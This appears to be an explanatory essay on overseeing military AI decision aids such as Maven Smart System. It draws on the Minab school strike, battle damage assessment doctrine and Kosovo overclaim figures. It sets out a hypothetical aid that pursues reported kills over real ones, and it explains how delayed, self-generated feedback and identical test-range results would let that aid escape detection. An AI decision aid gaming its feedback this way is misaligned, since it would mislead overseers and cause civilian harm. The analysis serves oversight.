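# How delayed strike results can hide a misaligned military decision aid

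## What it takes to see that a decision aid is misaligned

A military decision aid is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets to strike, for a person who then decides. Armed forces have used such programs since the 1970s, mostly under the name "decision support systems". Engineers wrote the early ones by hand, as decision trees. The newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military uses of AI. This makes oversight harder, because people can read a decision tree to find out what it favours, whereas a trained system favours whatever its training rewarded, which may not be what its designers intended.

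A decision aid is misaligned when it reliably pursues something other than what its users want. A ranking rule that rewards the wrong quantity is enough to cause this, without any scheming inside the software. An aid that pursues the right goal but gets it wrong has made a mistake and is not misaligned, however terrible the result. The overseer is the person or body that has to tell the two apart and decide whether to trust, restrict or withdraw the aid.

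To do that job well, the overseer needs the ground truth, which is what was actually at the target and what happened to it. Some version of it comes back as outcome feedback, which is information about a recommendation's results, given to the people who use, judge or train the aid. In the military, this feedback comes mainly through battle damage assessment (BDA), the official estimate of what a strike did to a target and to the system it belongs to. The reporting delay is the time between a recommendation and a trustworthy report of its result. During this delay, the overseer has to rely on proxy signals, which are early observations that stand in for the outcome, such as footage of an explosion or the share of suggestions that officers accept.

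### Three faults behind the same bad recommendation

Suppose a commander wants the enemy to have fewer missile launchers and can make one strike, on either of two sites. The numbers are invented.

| | Site A: tunnel mouth | Site B: vehicle in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a launcher is there | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a strike destroys it, if it is there | 50% | 90% |
| Launchers destroyed per strike, on average | 0.40 | 0.18 |
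| Chance that the first report reads "launcher destroyed" | 30% | 90% |

Site A is more than twice as good as Site B. If the aid recommends Site B, something has gone wrong, but the recommendation alone does not show what.

The aid's data may be out of date. Perhaps a launcher did park at Site B last month, and the aid's records still put the chance of finding one there at 60%. According to those records, a strike on Site B would destroy 0.54 launchers on average, so Site B would be the right recommendation if the records were current. Faulty historical data appears to be behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

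The aid may instead lack skill. Its pictures are from this morning, but its image model mistakes a lorry with a long load for a launcher and arrives at the same 60%. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that snow and dense foliage hinder the Pentagon's target-recognition software, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain where weather changes the landscape abruptly. One common cause of such errors is training data that differs from what the model encounters in the field, a risk that Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points out.

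The remaining possibility is that the aid pursues the wrong goal. Here its estimates are perfectly good. It puts the chance of a launcher at 80% for Site A and 20% for Site B, and it recommends Site B anyway, because it ranks sites by the chance of a reported kill, and 90% beats 30%. This is the misaligned aid. (How an aid could pick up such a goal from early feedback is a matter for a later section.)

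The officer at the screen sees the same suggestion whether the aid has a stale record, a poor image model or the wrong objective, but each fault needs a different repair. Fresh imagery fixes the stale record, and better training fixes the image model. Neither fixes an aid that optimizes for reported kills, though they might make it better at finding targets that look impressive when they burn. The misaligned aid would also be easy to miss in testing, because its rankings differ from a sound aid's only when reported kills differ from real ones. On a range where someone checks every hit in person, the two counts are the same, so both aids rank the targets identically.

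Honest targeting errors are common enough that they could hide many of the errors a misaligned aid causes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. If an aid sent strikes to the wrong vehicles for a bad reason, those strikes would add to the many that people had mistakenly made for ordinary reasons over the years.

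### How a fault comes to light

An overseer can discover a fault from the outcome, as when somebody reaches Site B and finds the remains of a lorry. A proxy signal can also reveal it, as when the reports list a dozen destroyed launchers but the enemy keeps firing as many missiles as before. Or the overseer can inspect the aid itself by checking the dates on its records, testing it on pictures whose contents are already known, and examining what its training rewarded.

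Inspection works best on faults other than a misaligned goal. People can find a stale record by checking its date before anyone fires, and they can find a weak image model by running it on a set of test pictures. A trained system's goal is harder to find because it isn't written down in the system, and the design documents show what the designers intended rather than what the system learned to pursue.

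When results come late, the overseer can't use outcomes to judge the aid. The overseer also can't tell whether to trust the proxies, since the only way to test a proxy is to compare it with later outcomes. Someone who has never seen a verified outcome (a result checked against evidence independent of both the aid and the unit that made the strike) cannot know whether footage of an explosion means the launcher was destroyed nine times in ten or four times in ten.

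Delay also hinders the detection of misalignment more than the detection of mistakes. One verified outcome can be enough to expose a wrong entry in a database. But one burnt lorry is compatible with all three faults, and with bad luck, since a site with an 80% chance of holding a launcher has none one time in five. Misalignment is defined by what an aid does "reliably", so detecting it takes many verified outcomes, all of which are delayed. Relying on early reports instead would favour the misaligned aid. In the example, that aid collects a report of "launcher destroyed" for 90% of strikes on sites like B, while a sound aid that keeps choosing sites like A collects one for 30%, so an overseer who compared the two on first reports would withdraw the sound one.

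### What Maven Smart System does

The best-documented aid in current use is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Project Maven still runs other work, including the image-recognition models that feed the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public description. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and the number has risen since. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image models pick out possible targets in live video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen.

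Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes three functions of the system: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. To generate targets, it cross-references classified military databases with open sources, which may include social media. To match munitions to targets, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, adds that the weapon recommendations account for stock levels and past performance against similar targets. The user can order the strike and then assess the damage by watching surveillance feeds, without leaving the program.

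According to CSIS, analysts review the labels that the image models produce. Chatham House reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the war in Iran, has said humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. This human involvement makes Maven a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't show how much people contribute when suggestions arrive quickly.

In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Over the first 38 days the total passed 13,000, or about 340 a day. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*,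 2026).

These figures count targets that American forces struck with Maven's help at any stage, whether or not Maven found them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that fixed sites come from a list the United States has compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. A White House accounting, which Klare sets out in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), breaks the 13,000 down into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets, 1,450 industrial targets and other categories, but it doesn't show how much of its command, air defence or industry Iran had lost.

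Calling a decision aid misaligned assumes that its users want something definite. According to Defense One, Shashank Joshi of The Economist criticized American targeting in this war as operationally excellent but lacking a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. If commanders want a high number of strikes, an aid that delivers one is doing what they ask. The fault is then in their instructions, and inspecting the software won't reveal it.

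### What the language model adds

A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write in ordinary language. Maven's image models and damage assessment are older than its language model, and Maven could run without the language model. Adding it opens Maven to more users, because they can ask questions in plain English (Al-Monitor, 2026). Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven cited by CSIS, says a language model can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and draw up courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency that then ran much of Maven said the language model increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of the tenfold increase from image recognition.

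Until the autumn of 2026, the model in Maven was Claude, made by Anthropic. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan to replace Claude. By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the change had already happened, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). "No operational impact" presumably means that work continued without interruption. Judging whether the new model's output is as sound as Claude's requires knowing outcomes, and verified results from that spring's strikes, whenever they come, will apply to a version of Maven that no longer exists.

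Sources disagree on whether the language model itself suggests targets. Three sources indicate that it does, or comes close to it. According to Air Force Times, Claude semi-autonomously ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate and rank lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, describes hundreds of suggested targets with precise coordinates and an order of priority.

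In the other account, Claude has a smaller role. Defense One, again drawing on Joshi, says that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules, as a sophisticated interface for the operator. Albergotti writes that Maven suggests targets while Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, goes further and writes that language models had nothing to do with the targeting in that strike.

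Some of this disagreement is about wording. "Maven, with Claude in it, suggested hundreds of targets" could be true even if Claude suggested none of them, and only the Air Force Times report clearly attributes the ranking to Claude. There is good evidence that Maven as a whole suggests targets, but what Claude contributes to those suggestions is unsettled. Chatham House considers it unclear how, and how far, American forces used any of these tools in Iran.

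Where an overseer should look for a wrong goal depends on whether the model ranks targets or only summarises. If it ranks targets, the wrong goal could sit in the ranking. If it only summarises, a wrong goal could still do harm through what the summaries omit. That would be harder to spot because a summary does not look like a recommendation. Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and note that both can make exactly the same mistakes, though their outputs carry different weight.

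### Feedback that passes through the aid

Maven both suggests targets and helps to assess the damage from strikes, so the feedback may not be independent of the software it is supposed to check. RUSI lists post-strike assessment among the targeting tasks for which militaries use AI-enabled tools. According to Klare, the system can review damage assessment reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists, all within minutes.

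An image model labels the lorry at Site B a launcher, the strike burns it, and the label is still on the map when someone reviews the footage. The wreck is consistent with a launcher, so the report reads "launcher destroyed". If that report then enters the record of past performance against similar targets, it will count in favour of using the same weapon next time. Nobody has rechecked whether the vehicle was a launcher, so the original error is recorded as a success, and the more such successes the record holds, the better the aid looks.

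How often this happens in Maven is not public. Different modules may suggest strikes and assess their results, and an analyst with a fresh source of information can stop an error from carrying over from suggestion to assessment. But separate modules are not independent if they share labels and databases, because an error in the shared data will appear in both the suggestion and the assessment and look like agreement.

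### Mistakes on record, and no established misalignment

Published sources up to early December 2026 do not appear to contain an established case of a military decision aid that was misaligned rather than mistaken, though they do contain errors and disputed harm. For example, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists Maven's part in the campaign as harm from an AI system. However, AI generated that entry from press reports, and fuller accounts attribute the harm to human error and outdated information. Neither the entry nor the fuller accounts describe a system with a wrong goal.

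In an older case, even the basic facts took years to come out. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson. If the survivor is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the inference drawn from that detection was a mistake, possibly one that people made without any help from the software.

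The lack of an established case of misalignment is weak evidence that Maven is sound, not evidence that it is misaligned. To show misalignment, someone would need a large set of verified outcomes and a record of which ones began with a suggestion from the aid. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version of the same investigation, notes that the number of strikes Maven has helped with in Iraq and Syria since late 2017 remains classified. The military itself may not know whether Maven contributed to a particular strike. In February 2024 American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and a senior Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication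 of it at any point in the targeting, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those 85.

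## Finding out which strike results will be reported, and when

American forces use a standard procedure, called combat assessment, to work out what a strike did and what to do next. An overseer who knows the procedure can predict which results will come back, how soon and from whom. *CJCSI 3162.02* (2019), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction since replaced by a newer edition, lists what analysts should write beside the picture of a damaged target, including the time of the strike, the weapons, the damage, the analyst's confidence and any advice to strike again. The list has no entry for the person or program that proposed the target. Unless a command keeps that record somewhere else, nobody can trace even a perfect damage report back to a decision aid. Central Command described roughly this situation after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

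### What analysts check after a strike

Battle damage assessment (BDA), the best-known part of combat assessment, has three phases. In the other parts, analysts judge how well the weapon worked, what else it damaged and whether to strike again.

| Assessment | Question | Main evidence | How analysts grade it | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage (phase 1) | What did the weapon break? | Often a single source, such as aircraft video or a crew's report | Possible, probable or confirmed | Soon enough to guide the current fighting |
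| Functional damage (phase 2) | Can the target still do its job, and if not, for how long? | All available sources | A damage level, plus "operational", "limited" or "non-operational" | In time to plan the next round of air missions |
| Target system (phase 3) | How much has the wider system lost, for example the enemy's air defences? | Earlier reports on many targets, plus other intelligence | The same damage levels, with a statement of confidence | No standard time |
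| Munitions effectiveness | Did the weapon work as expected? | Data on its release, impact and fuze | Comparison with expected performance | Quickly for crews, much later for weapon developers |
| Collateral damage | What else did the weapon damage? | Signs of damage outside the target | Described when analysts notice it | With the phase 1 or phase 2 report |
| Restrike recommendation | Should we hit it again? | Whatever the damage estimate rests on | Less reliable in the earliest reports | With a report from any phase |

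The US Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) illustrates the three phases with an attack on a headquarters. Analysts first find structural damage to 40% of the west wing. They then learn that the wing held sensitive communications equipment and that the headquarters has stopped commanding anyone. Finally, they conclude that units near the front now have to rely on slower and more vulnerable ways of communicating. The guide states that "instantaneous ground truth is impossible" and that a full assessment would take too long even in a perfect world, so the military splits the work into phases that match its planning cycle.

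A strike can look much better in phase 1 than in phase 2. In an example from a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, a strike destroys the generator that powers a facility, and analysts mark the generator "confirmed destroyed". The facility also has two backup generators in unknown locations. Analysts assume that both work, so they rate the damage to the facility as light and expect it to have power over the next 24 hours. According to the same instruction, a factory with a hole in its roof may still run at full capacity.

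The instruction sets no deadlines in hours or days. Each command should publish its own in its BDA plan, which an overseer can ask for before the first strike. A deadline can run from the attack or from when analysts receive intelligence about the attack's effects. If it runs from the intelligence and nobody collects any, the report is never officially late.

### Which reports could expose a bad recommendation

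A report that a weapon hit its aim point, the exact spot planners chose for it, provides no evidence of whether the spot was worth hitting. Suppose a guided missile hits its aim point 95% of the time, whether the vehicle there is a launcher or a lorry. An overseer who gave the recommendation a 70% chance of being sound should still give it 70% after hearing of the hit, because a hit was equally likely either way. Much of the evidence from phase 1 is of this kind. A picture of the wreck helps only if it shows what kind of vehicle was hit.

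Phase 2 has a better chance, because analysts draw on every source and consider what the target was for. But some of their reasoning is mechanical. In the generator example, they rate the generator "functionally destroyed" simply because phase 1 found it destroyed. By the same rule, they would record the mislabelled lorry from the previous section as a functionally destroyed launcher.

Analysts can also look for battle damage indicators, which are measurable signs that a target has stopped working. After an attack on a power station, they might check whether lights are out, whether backup generators are running, or whether local news reports a power cut. If the "power station" was really a warehouse, the lights stay on, and an alert analyst might wonder why. But the lights also stay on when a bomb does too little damage or the enemy has a spare supply. An analyst who trusts the target's label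 would probably accept one of those explanations and recommend a second strike on the warehouse.

Analysts don't assess whether the strikes achieved anything until phase 3. In the invented launcher example from the previous section, suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and the aid picks 20 targets. A sound aid that chooses sites like A destroys 8 launchers on average, and a misaligned one that chooses sites like B destroys 3.6. Phase 1 reports would show 6 kills for the sound aid and 18 for the misaligned one. A phase 3 analyst with good independent intelligence would find about 92 launchers left after the sound aid's strikes and 96 after the misaligned aid's. That difference correctly favors the sound aid, but it is small, and intelligence about a hidden force is rarely so exact. An analyst who only added up the earlier reports would wrongly conclude that the misaligned aid had done better.

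This is a practical danger because phase 3 draws on the reports from phases 1 and 2. The Air Force guide tells planners to judge attacks on enemy supply lines by their effect on the enemy's activity, and calls aircrews' reports of destroyed trucks "probably the poorest method" of analysis. It also lists sorties flown, bombs dropped and days in combat as measures of very little use. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, said he had to rely on these measures anyway.

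The other three products each test something narrower. Munitions effectiveness assessment could catch an aid that keeps choosing the wrong weapon, which matters for a system like Maven that ranks weapons as well as targets. It can't show that the target was wrong, and according to the US Air Force, people overlook it in wartime more often than any other part of combat assessment. Collateral damage assessment can reveal civilian harm, but it covers only damage beyond the intended target. If a wrong record leads planners to aim at a house, an assessor who looks only at the buildings around it may find nothing to report. Assessors who recommend a restrike take the target's value for granted. Their recommendation also goes back into the process for nominating and approving targets, so if a strike fails to destroy a target that the aid was wrong to recommend, the result can be another bad recommendation.

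It also matters who writes these reports. The unit that made the strike gives the first estimate of physical damage and may ask to attack again before any analyst has looked at the evidence. Specialist agencies elsewhere can do much of the later work, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave final authority over the assessment with the command that the strikes supported. This arrangement doesn't imply dishonesty, and the command usually has the best information. Still, a phase 1 report alone doesn't verify the outcome, because it depends on the unit whose strike it describes.

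### Why the slower assessments fall behind

The reports that could be most useful to an overseer are also the ones that armed forces have struggled to produce. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon told Congress that its main finding about battle damage assessment (BDA) was that it had been "slow and inadequate". According to Diehl and Sloan's *Battle Damage Assessment* (2005), the Pentagon set up a programme in 2000 to repair the process, but the pace of operations in Afghanistan and Iraq overwhelmed the assessors again, and they drew much of the same criticism as in 1991.

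Some of the delays the programme found had little to do with how hard a target was to see. During a 2002 exercise in Korea, the simulation and the participants' databases used different versions of a standard message format, which created a 24-hour backlog of strike reports. Assessment teams didn't always hear about last-minute changes to the target list, so they risked assessing targets that were no longer valid. Analysts relied almost entirely on imagery, even though the exercise could supply reports from more than 50 other kinds of source. Better software and training can fix problems like these, and the programme fixed several of them.

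Competition for sensors is harder to fix. A drone can't assess past strikes while it is searching for new targets, and Diehl and Sloan describe a "continuous tug-of-war" between the two jobs. Some officers thought damage assessment already took too many sensors away from the search for targets. There are far more drones and satellites now than in 2005, and image models can help analyze what they collect. But a decision aid that suggests targets faster also creates more strikes to assess, so there may well still be too few sensors for both jobs.

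As weapons became more accurate, commanders increasingly avoided the wait for a formal assessment by accepting predicted damage, such as the output of a computer model. This is reasonable for deciding whether to send another aircraft, because a bomb of known power that lands in the right place and explodes properly has probably wrecked the building. But an overseer can't use the prediction to judge the aid, because the prediction assumes the aid identified the target correctly. Opponents of the practice also objected that predicted damage to one target doesn't show whether the wider system lost anything.

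### The Minab school strike

The strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab shows that details of what happened can emerge far apart in time, even when it is widely known that something went wrong. Some of the timeline comes second-hand, from outlets summarising CNN and Bloomberg.

- **28 February 2026.** Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on the first day of the war. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the dead at more than 150, with estimates as high as 175.
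- **Within hours.** American officials knew that their own forces were responsible, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) carries this claim. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.
- **Within about a week.** Analysts reportedly finished two phases of an intelligence review.
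- **March.** The military opened a separate investigation and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.
- **19 June.** The Pentagon was in the final stages of an investigation, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).
- **Early July.** The third phase of the intelligence review had reportedly still not begun. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of CNN's reporting, describes a delay of months.
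- **13 July.** Members of Congress demanded the findings, as reported by Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
- **September.** Bloomberg published an account of an internal review that the Pentagon had not released.
- **Early December.** The Pentagon still does not appear to have published its findings, 40 weeks after the strike.

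The June and July entries probably concern different inquiries, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. The investigation that opened in March could have been nearly finished when the last phase of the intelligence review had not yet started. The phases of that review also may not match the three phases of BDA, so the timeline doesn't prove that phase 3 of BDA failed.

Even the first two phases were slow compared with the pace of the war. At the average rate of strikes, American forces had probably hit more than 2,000 targets by the time analysts finished those phases. The total had passed 13,000 by early April, and about three months later the third phase had reportedly still not begun. Most of whatever the inquiries learned about the cause came too late to change how those targets were chosen. A commander who knew within hours that the missiles were American could have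 ordered an immediate check of similar targets, but there is no public record of whether anyone did.

The cause is in dispute. The early accounts described in the previous section blamed people or outdated information rather than AI. Bloomberg's account, which cites officials involved in the unreleased review, lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. Erfan summarised it under the headline "Pentagon Blames AI", which goes well beyond Bloomberg's account because AI is only one of the four factors listed.

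These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. An old record may have described the building as military, and a program may have passed that record along quickly. Analysts who once spent hours on such checks may have been too few, or too trusting, to catch the error. "Overreliance" is a criticism of how people used the software, and it would apply even if the software worked as its designers intended. So the Bloomberg account weakens the claim that AI played no part, but it is no evidence that the aid was misaligned. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know when the imagery was taken, how the target database described the building, whether any program proposed it as a target, and which checks people skipped.

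If a wrong record did put the school on the target list, the strike also shows the weakness of phase 1. The missiles would have hit where planners aimed them, so a report covering only aim points and physical damage would have counted two hits. The error came to light because children died and people in Minab reported the deaths. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would not have drawn reporters or questions from Congress.

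### The assessment of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025

Phase 3 depends heavily on the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's template for phase 3 reports lists the DIA's contact details, and The Bulwark describes damage assessment as one of the main duties of DIA analysts, many of whom work inside military staffs. In June 2025, one of the agency's assessments set off a public dispute.

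On 22 June, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump announced that the sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later, CNN and other news organisations reported that the DIA had concluded in an early assessment that the strikes had probably set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months and had not destroyed its core components. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that it was preliminary and that the agency had low confidence in it. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, then said that new intelligence showed that several key facilities would take years to rebuild.

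Low confidence was the right label for such an early estimate. At Fordow, satellites could photograph the bomb holes in the mountain, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium were deep underground. Analysts had to infer functional damage from the craters, and then infer from that the effect on the whole nuclear programme. According to the doctrine, the first functional estimates may be less reliable because they rest on limited intelligence. The estimates of "months" and "years" were both judgements about things nobody outside Iran could inspect, and the leak of the first doesn't make it more accurate than the second.

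In August 2025 Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. According to press reports, the stated reason was a loss of confidence, and the Pentagon gave no further public explanation. Some critics in Congress saw the dismissal as punishment for unwelcome intelligence. But Hegseth removed two other senior officers at about the same time, neither of whom ran an intelligence agency, and the order of events cannot establish a motive. There is also no public evidence that anyone at the DIA changed an assessment because of the dispute.

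This case did not involve a decision aid, but it is relevant because the agency best placed to judge whether a campaign achieved its aims belongs to the department that carried out the campaign. An overseer who plans to rely on phase 3 should ask who can revise a finding and whether the original version is kept.

### Late, never collected, withheld or altered

When a result is missing, an overseer needs to know why, because each reason leaves a different hole in the evidence.

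A late result arrives after the decisions it could have informed, so the overseer cannot use it to restrict the aid in time. It still has some value if someone recorded which version of the software made the recommendation and what data the software had that day.

Other results never come because nobody looked. The drone left to find another target, or the commander accepted a prediction of the damage and moved on. This loss is often permanent, since the enemy clears the wreckage and memories fade. Without these results, an overseer can't calculate how often the aid is wrong. If analysts checked 50 strikes out of 500 and found 5 bad targets, the overall error rate is 10% only if the 50 were typical of the rest, and analysts tend to check the strikes that are easiest to see or most important to the commander. Strike results also leave out the sites that the aid rejected, which a later section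 covers. Predicted damage makes missing observations harder to notice, because a database can show an entry for every strike when people observed only some of them.

A withheld result is different because somebody has it. The Minab findings are withheld from the public and from the members of Congress who demanded them, though perhaps not from an overseer inside the Pentagon. Secrecy can have a good reason, since a published damage assessment shows the enemy what to repair and what the attacker can see. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the military's own verdict on the aid. It probably skews what they do see, too, because officials have less reason to hold back a success than an embarrassment. An overseer with a security clearance can sometimes get access to the withheld results, and one without clearance can at least ask how many assessments have been completed and when, which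 reveals much less than the assessments themselves.

An altered result does the most damage because it looks like evidence. Someone might change "probable" to "confirmed", or replace the analyst's figure with one the commander prefers. The overseer then has reason to doubt the rest of the record, because the same people may have handled other entries. Revision alone is not a sign of alteration, however. The doctrine tells analysts to update an assessment whenever new information arrives, and a first estimate that never changed would be more suspicious than one that did. An honest revision has evidence behind it, so an overseer needs to see the earlier version, the date of the change, who made it and the new intelligence that justified it.

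## Measuring how far strike reports overstate success

An overclaim is a reported success that did not happen, or was smaller than reported. To find out how far a set of reports overstates success, an overseer can wait for a better count and divide:

overclaim ratio = successes claimed ÷ successes in the later count

If pilots claim 30 tanks and a survey finds they destroyed 10, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the totals agree, and a ratio below 1 means the pilots did better than they reported.

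The claim and the later count must cover the same kind of target, the same dates and the same degree of damage. Dividing 30 tanks "hit" by 10 tanks "burnt out" makes little sense, because some of the other 20 may have lost a track and gone in for repair. The ratio will also be too high if the later count is too low, for instance because the enemy towed wrecks away before the surveyors arrived.

Totals can also agree when the individual reports are wrong. Suppose pilots claim to have destroyed 10 tanks, but 5 of the claims are false and the same pilots destroyed 5 other tanks without noticing. The ratio of claimed to actual kills is still 1. These errors matter to an overseer judging a decision aid, who has to match each result to the recommendation behind it.

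The three campaigns below show how unreliable strike reports can be. They do not show that any AI system was misaligned.

### Kosovo in 1999

On 10 June 1999, at the end of NATO's 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, the American defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Hugh Shelton, gave figures for the Yugoslav army's losses in Kosovo. Six days later a Serbian general gave much lower ones. NATO published a reassessment in September, and in May 2000 Newsweek reported how many wrecks a NATO survey team had found. Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) prints all four sets of figures. In the table, the number in brackets is the overclaim ratio of Cohen and Shelton's figure if the figure in that row is correct.

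| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO reassessment, September 1999 | 93 (1.3) | 153 (1.4) | 389 (1.2) |
| Wrecks reported by Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 (8.6) | 18 (12) | 20 (23) |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 (9.2) | 6 (37) | 27 (17) |

Much of this range arises because the figures count different things. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, points out that the June briefing slide did not specify whether its numbers meant vehicles destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. When Cohen presented the slide, he spoke of "destroying" the vehicles. The September figures count "successful strikes", meaning that an aircraft delivered a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. Newsweek's figures count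 wrecks.

Another problem is that the first column includes self-propelled guns, which are tracked artillery pieces that look like tanks from the air. The survey team found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, so the comparable number is 26, and the ratio falls from 8.6 to 4.6.

NATO also accepted the figure of 26. Haun (2019) writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that NATO's count of 93 tanks consisted of 26 destroyed outright and 67 severely damaged. The dispute is therefore over the 67 vehicles that left no wreck.

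**How NATO reached its figures.** *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority* (Thomas, 2000) records that by July General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had already cut the claim to 110 tanks, 210 carriers and 449 guns and mortars. He then ordered a fuller study under an Air Force general, John Corley. Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) describes about 200 people working around the clock for nine weeks on 1,955 pilot reports. They accepted a report only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite or drone image, or a forward air controller's account. They rejected nearly half of the reports and left out another 60 tanks that they thought NATO had probably hit.

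The survey team, a much smaller group of about 30, visited more than 400 sites in July. Its main job was to study how the weapons had performed, and Corley's study used the team's findings as one of several sources. Newsweek obtained a draft of the team's report and accused the Air Force of suppressing it. The Air Force replied that the draft had gone to several other agencies.

**Dummy targets.** Corley's analysts identified 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%. Thomas cites a magazine report of 500 hits on decoys from 3,000 precision weapons, which would be 17%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of accepted strikes and the other a share of weapons. The count of 25 is a minimum, because a decoy that fooled both the pilot and the second source would have been counted as a real vehicle. A tank made of wood and canvas would also leave no hulk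 for a survey team to find. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* adds that some of the bombed equipment NATO officers found was obsolete, and some was sitting on blocks.

The Air Force replied to Newsweek that a missing wreck does not prove a missed strike. By July some strike sites were three months old, and the most recent were four weeks old. Armies routinely recover damaged vehicles, and the Serbs had about ten days to withdraw and, according to Air Force Magazine, about a hundred heavy transporters.

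John Barry of Newsweek answered in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). He wrote that the team had gone to almost every site and had found no debris in the craters and no marks from dragging or towing. He accepted that the Serbs might have removed damaged vehicles, but not that they would "vacuum every crater". He also wrote that 55% of the validated strikes had only one source besides the pilot, and that in just over four in ten of those cases the source was a flash seen by an infrared satellite. A flash shows that a bomb went off, but usually not what it hit. If Barry is right, the only evidence for more than a fifth of NATO's validated strikes was the pilot's report and a flash.

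Stephen Aubin, replying for the other side, wrote that the extra source in these single-source cases was strong enough to remove all doubt. He did not discuss the flashes, but he pointed to video of Serbian transporters carrying off equipment under tarpaulins and noted that analysts who watched the final withdrawal could not have seen equipment that had already left.

Nardulli and colleagues mostly support Barry. They write that the Yugoslav army had few heavy movers, that these were under constant threat of air attack, and that the army had little reason to take risks for scrap. They also looked at the inventories that Yugoslavia filed each year under an arms-control agreement. Between January 1999 and January 2000, its tanks fell from 1,025 to 1,016 and its carriers from 787 to 767. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Yugoslavia supplied them itself, a repaired tank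 stays in the inventory, and the count fell by only 9 tanks although the surveyors found 14 tank wrecks.

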